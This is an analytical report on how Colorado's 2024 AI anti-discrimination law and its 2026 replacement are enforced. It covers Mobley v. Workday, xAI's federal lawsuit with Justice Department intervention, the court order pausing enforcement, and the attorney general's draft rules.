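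*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading example. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023, he sued Workday, rather than the employers, in a California federal court.

In July 2024 the judge allowed the plaintiff's main claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. That order was preliminary and did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

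The case shows that an applicant can get past the first stage of a lawsuit against a software company without relying on an AI law or seeing how the software works. But getting that far took more than two years, and few rejected applicants have the time or the lawyers for that. A California trial judge's reading of federal law also doesn't bind Colorado's courts.

Discrimination law also does not help people whom a system treats badly for other reasons. Suppose a tenant-screening tool confuses an applicant with a stranger who has the same name and an eviction record. Under the 2024 Act, she could have asked the landlord to correct the data and reconsider. If the landlord had ignored her, only the attorney general could have enforced the Act, though she might have had a claim over the mistake under federal credit-reporting law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026)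 criticizes the 2026 Act for the same problem, since it gives people rights to correction and human review that they cannot enforce in court themselves.

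## How far should the attorney general's powers reach? The lawsuit and the 2026 replacement

The 2024 Act would have let the attorney general examine how a company tested and monitored its AI even if no one had complained. Critics wanted the office to investigate only after something had gone wrong, as it usually does under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act. Weiser came to agree with them, and in 2026 the legislature gave them most of what they wanted.

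### Supervision in advance or investigation after harm

The best argument for advance access is that biased software often looks normal from the outside. Suppose a hiring tool passes 60 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women. Women pass at two-thirds of the men's rate, below the four-fifths ratio that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough warning sign of discrimination in hiring. A rejected woman sees only her own rejection, while the employer can calculate both rates. The attorney general could have demanded the employer's analysis of the risk of discrimination.

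The duty to report discrimination was a weaker tool because it relied on companies to report evidence against themselves. A developer's own tests could trigger a report, so a cautious lawyer might have advised less testing. The Act required developers to describe their tests but did not set a minimum amount of testing.

Opponents objected to the cost and to how much the Act left to one official's judgment. Even a large employer with a fair tool would have had to write a risk management policy and a yearly assessment. It would also have had to guess what "reasonable care" meant for software, because the attorney general had not yet written any rules.

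Polis signed the Act "with reservations". In his signing statement, which xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes, he criticized the Act for "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He was objecting to what counted as a violation, not to who enforced it. His criticism also made the Act sound more novel than it was, since federal employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, and the 2024 Act covered only differences in treatment or impact that were "unlawful".

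In their June 2024 letter, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez proposed to replace proactive disclosure with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact. Less than four weeks after the signing, Rodriguez, the Act's sponsor, and Weiser, its only enforcer, both wanted to give up its most unusual powers. Agencies seldom ask for less authority, so Weiser's position is fairly strong evidence that the powers would have been hard to use.

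Agreement on the details took much longer. In February 2025, a state task force on AI reported firm disagreement over whether companies should get a chance to fix violations before the attorney general sued. That August, Weiser called the Act "really problematic". On March 17, 2026, a working group that Polis had convened the previous October proposed dropping the duty to prevent discrimination and narrowing what developers had to disclose. So the state was already moving toward a narrower law when xAI sued three weeks later.

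### What xAI and the Justice Department argued

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026. Having a single enforcer made the Act easier to challenge. If district attorneys and private citizens could also have sued, an order against Weiser would not have stopped them. xAI asked the court to protect only xAI, and it challenged only the Act's requirements for developers.

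Much of the complaint concerned free speech and interstate commerce, but xAI also attacked the disclosures the attorney general would have relied on. It argued that the reports to the attorney general, the documents for customers and the website statement were all compelled speech. Courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that dictate what someone says. They are more lenient when a business has to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information, but xAI argued that the exception did not apply because researchers disagree about how to measure and correct bias.

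xAI also proposed an alternative, which was for Colorado to test AI models itself and publish the results. That could work for Grok, since anyone can use it. It would work much less well for a hiring tool that an employer has configured with its own cutoff score and uses only on its own applicants. The state would still need the employer's records to find out what happened to them.

The free speech argument is stronger against the public website statement than against documents that a company gives a regulator in confidence. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, one of the precedents xAI cited, a federal appeals court held in 2024 that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they handled certain kinds of content. California's attorney general had to publish those reports, whereas the documents that Colorado's attorney general could demand under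 the 2024 Act were exempt from the state's open records law. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Colorado, which is in a different federal circuit.

xAI's other objection was that the Act was too vague and gave the attorney general too much discretion. A developer had 90 days to act on a "credible report" of discrimination, and xAI asked whether one customer's complaint would be enough. That is a fair criticism, because the Act did not define the term. The objection to "reasonable care" is weaker, since courts apply that standard in every negligence case.

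xAI also warned that the attorney general, who would both write the rules and choose the targets, could enforce the Act "arbitrarily against his political opponents". Nothing in Weiser's record under the Act supports that, because he never enforced it. A sole enforcer could still ignore violations by political allies, and no one else could have sued them under the Act. A company that he did sue, on the other hand, would have had a judge to decide whether it had broken the law.

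The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. It mainly argued that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some efforts to increase diversity.

As part of that claim, the department objected that deployers had to look for risks and correct them "without any judicial finding of unlawfulness", in a passage quoted on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page. Plenty of ordinary regulation works that way. Food companies, for example, must control contamination risks before a court finds that they have made anyone ill. The department's better point was that a company might correct a gap between racial groups by treating people differently because of their race, which can itself be illegal.

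The department also argued that the Act's "onerous policy, assessment, and disclosure requirements" would fall hardest on small businesses and start-ups (The Colorado Sun, 2026). This was only partly right, because the Act's small-business exemption covered most small deployers, but not start-ups that developed high-risk systems.

Colorado has not answered any of these arguments in court. The attorney general's office declined to comment on the federal intervention, according to Mekelburg's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*. Weiser's formal answer was due on June 12, but the parties agreed to suspend the case before then.

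### What the attorney general agreed not to do

In his *Minute Order* (2026), dated April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement by granting a joint motion from xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser. The order was not a temporary restraining order, although some accounts described it as one. Chung did not decide whether the Act was constitutional or whether xAI was likely to win.

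The order covers the 2026 Act as well as the 2024 Act, because it applies to "any legislation replacing or amending SB24-205" from the 2026 session. It has three main terms:

- The attorney general may not start enforcement, or even an investigation, over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.
- xAI must make that request within 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules.
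- The court's other deadlines are on hold until it rules on the request.

The ban on enforcement protects every company the law covers, not only xAI. Suppose the attorney general adopts final rules on December 21, 2026. xAI would have until January 18, 2027, to ask for an injunction. If the court refused it on April 1, the attorney general could act on violations that occurred on or after April 16. An employer that failed to send the required notices in February would be safe from enforcement over those notices, even after April.

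The order does not cover what happens if xAI misses its deadline or drops the case. The attorney general would probably then have to ask the court to lift the ban. The order does not limit the attorney general's other powers, so the office could still sue a company for lying about what its AI product does.

Weiser gave up little by agreeing to this. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*, the joint motion already stated that he did not intend to enforce either law until he finished writing rules. The order made this binding and extended it until after the court's ruling.

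The case was still open in mid-November 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, updated on November 16, shows no request for an injunction and no ruling since April. If xAI continues the suit, it will probably have to rewrite much of its complaint, because the 2026 Act dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

### What the 2026 Act kept, dropped and added

The 2026 Act gives the attorney general far less to enforce than SB 24-205 did. It regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which it defines as technology that processes personal data and produces output used in decisions about individuals. Its main duties apply when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

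| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Legal route | Deceptive trade practice | Deceptive trade practice |
| Private lawsuits | Barred | No new right to sue |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments and risk management policies | Yes, for most deployers | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
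| Document demands without suspicion | Yes | No express power |
| Records | Deployers' impact assessments, for three years after last use | Developers' and deployers' proof of compliance, for at least three years |
| Cure period | None | 60 days, until 2030 |
| Special defenses | Presumption of reasonable care; affirmative defense | None |
| Attorney general's rules | Optional | Required on notices and consumer rights; optional otherwise |
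| Attorney general's reports on enforcement | None | January 2028 and January 2029 |

Three provisions of section 1706 reserve enforcement of the Act to the attorney general. Section 1706(1)(b) gives the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce the duties in sections 1702 to 1705, which cover documentation, records, notices and consumers' rights. Section 1706(4) adds that the Act creates no new private right of action. That alone might have left a loophole, because a rejected applicant could have argued that she was using an existing right to sue over deceptive trade practices under section 6-1-113. Section 1706(2)(b) closes the loophole by overriding any part of the Colorado Consumer Protection Act that conflicts with the attorney general's exclusive authority.

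Section 1706(4) also preserves people's existing rights under that law and others. A renter who met the usual requirements could therefore still sue a landlord for falsely claiming that a person reviews every application. She could not sue merely because the landlord failed to send her a notice that the 2026 Act requires.

The Act may leave a gap in the attorney general's exclusive enforcement power over hospitals and other organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Section 1708 exempts them from sections 1701 to 1706, except for employment decisions, but requires them to tell patients that they use advanced technology. The exempted sections include the clauses that bar district attorneys from enforcing the Act. Because violating any part of the Act is a deceptive trade practice, a district attorney could argue that the ordinary enforcement rules apply to a hospital that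 gives no notice. Patients would have a weaker case for suing, since section 1709 repeats that the Act creates no new private right of action.

The attorney general can still examine and subpoena company records under sections 6-1-107 and 6-1-108. The new notices may help establish the reasonable cause those sections require. A company must explain an adverse decision within 30 days and tell people how to find out which system it used, so complaints to the attorney general should contain more useful detail.

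Subpoenaed records may be less useful than before. Companies must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", such as version numbers and change logs. But the Act no longer requires them to analyze whether a system discriminates, so those records may contain nothing about discrimination.

The grocery distributor in Aurora used an online test that marked down 50 applicants with impaired hands. Under the 2026 Act, it could post a notice about the test, explain each rejection, and offer to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision. If it did all this properly, the attorney general would have no case under the Act, however biased the test was. The applicants would have to rely on discrimination law, and the Colorado General Assembly provided for courts to divide fault under that law between the distributor and the software company.

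If the distributor sent no explanations, the attorney general would first have to decide whether the distributor could still cure the violation. If so, the distributor would get 60 days to send the explanations, and the attorney general could sue only if it didn't. The office can skip this step if it can show that a company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The Act does not specify whether 50 missing letters from one faulty process count as a repeated violation.

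The cure period and the yearly reports both expire on January 1, 2030. The reports must give the number of lawsuits, cure periods offered and cure periods that companies failed to meet, with separate figures for developers and deployers. They should reveal enforcement that happens by letter, without a lawsuit, and Colorado's experience with its privacy law suggests this is worthwhile. But the reporting requirement ends just as the attorney general can again sue without warning, when the public would have more reason to want the figures.

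### The rules and the next attorney general

The 2026 Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. The attorney general's office filed a first draft on August 11, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page. The office released a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26.

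Parts of the August draft would make violations easier to prove. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a company would break the law if it could not accurately explain the main reasons for an adverse decision. The attorney general could act against an employer that relied on a system it did not understand, without having to prove bias. When a person reviewed a decision, the company would also have to keep records that investigators could subpoena, covering the reviewer's training, the evidence available and a written justification for the result.

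The meaning of "materially influence" matters even more, because it determines which decisions the attorney general can police at all. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions. The first would count a system's output unless its effect was trivial. The second would let a company avoid coverage by showing that other evidence played a significantly larger role. If a landlord's staff read a tenant-screening score alongside pay stubs and references, the first definition would probably cover the decision, but the second might not.

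Crenshaw (2026) says in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, that the office chose the second version in October. Crenshaw welcomed the choice but objected to an accompanying presumption. If staff saw a score about a person and the decision matched it, the office would presume that the score had materially influenced the decision. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer may reach the same result independently.

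That is true, but the company can rebut the presumption, and it has the evidence about how its staff decided. The legislature also expressly allowed the attorney general to write presumptions on this point.

Crenshaw also wanted more time. In a cover letter to the October draft, the office had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted to the law. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions or define the violations it covers. The Chamber asked for companies' obligations to start at least 12 months after the final rules were published, or for a grace period or staged deadlines. If the office could not delay the obligations, the Chamber wanted it to put the enforcement policy in the rules.

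EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified on October 26 that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The narrower test for "materially influence" could have that effect, because it favors a company that can show its staff looked at something besides the score.

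The Chamber is right that the enforcement promise is not binding. Jena Griswold, a Democrat who has been Colorado's secretary of state since 2019, won the November election to succeed Weiser. She can drop the policy when she takes office on January 12, 2027, 11 days after the 2026 Act takes effect.

Griswold cannot ignore the cure period or the April 27 order. xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, so she will automatically replace him as the defendant. Until the court rules on an injunction or lifts the order, the order protects companies more firmly than anything in Weiser's cover letter.
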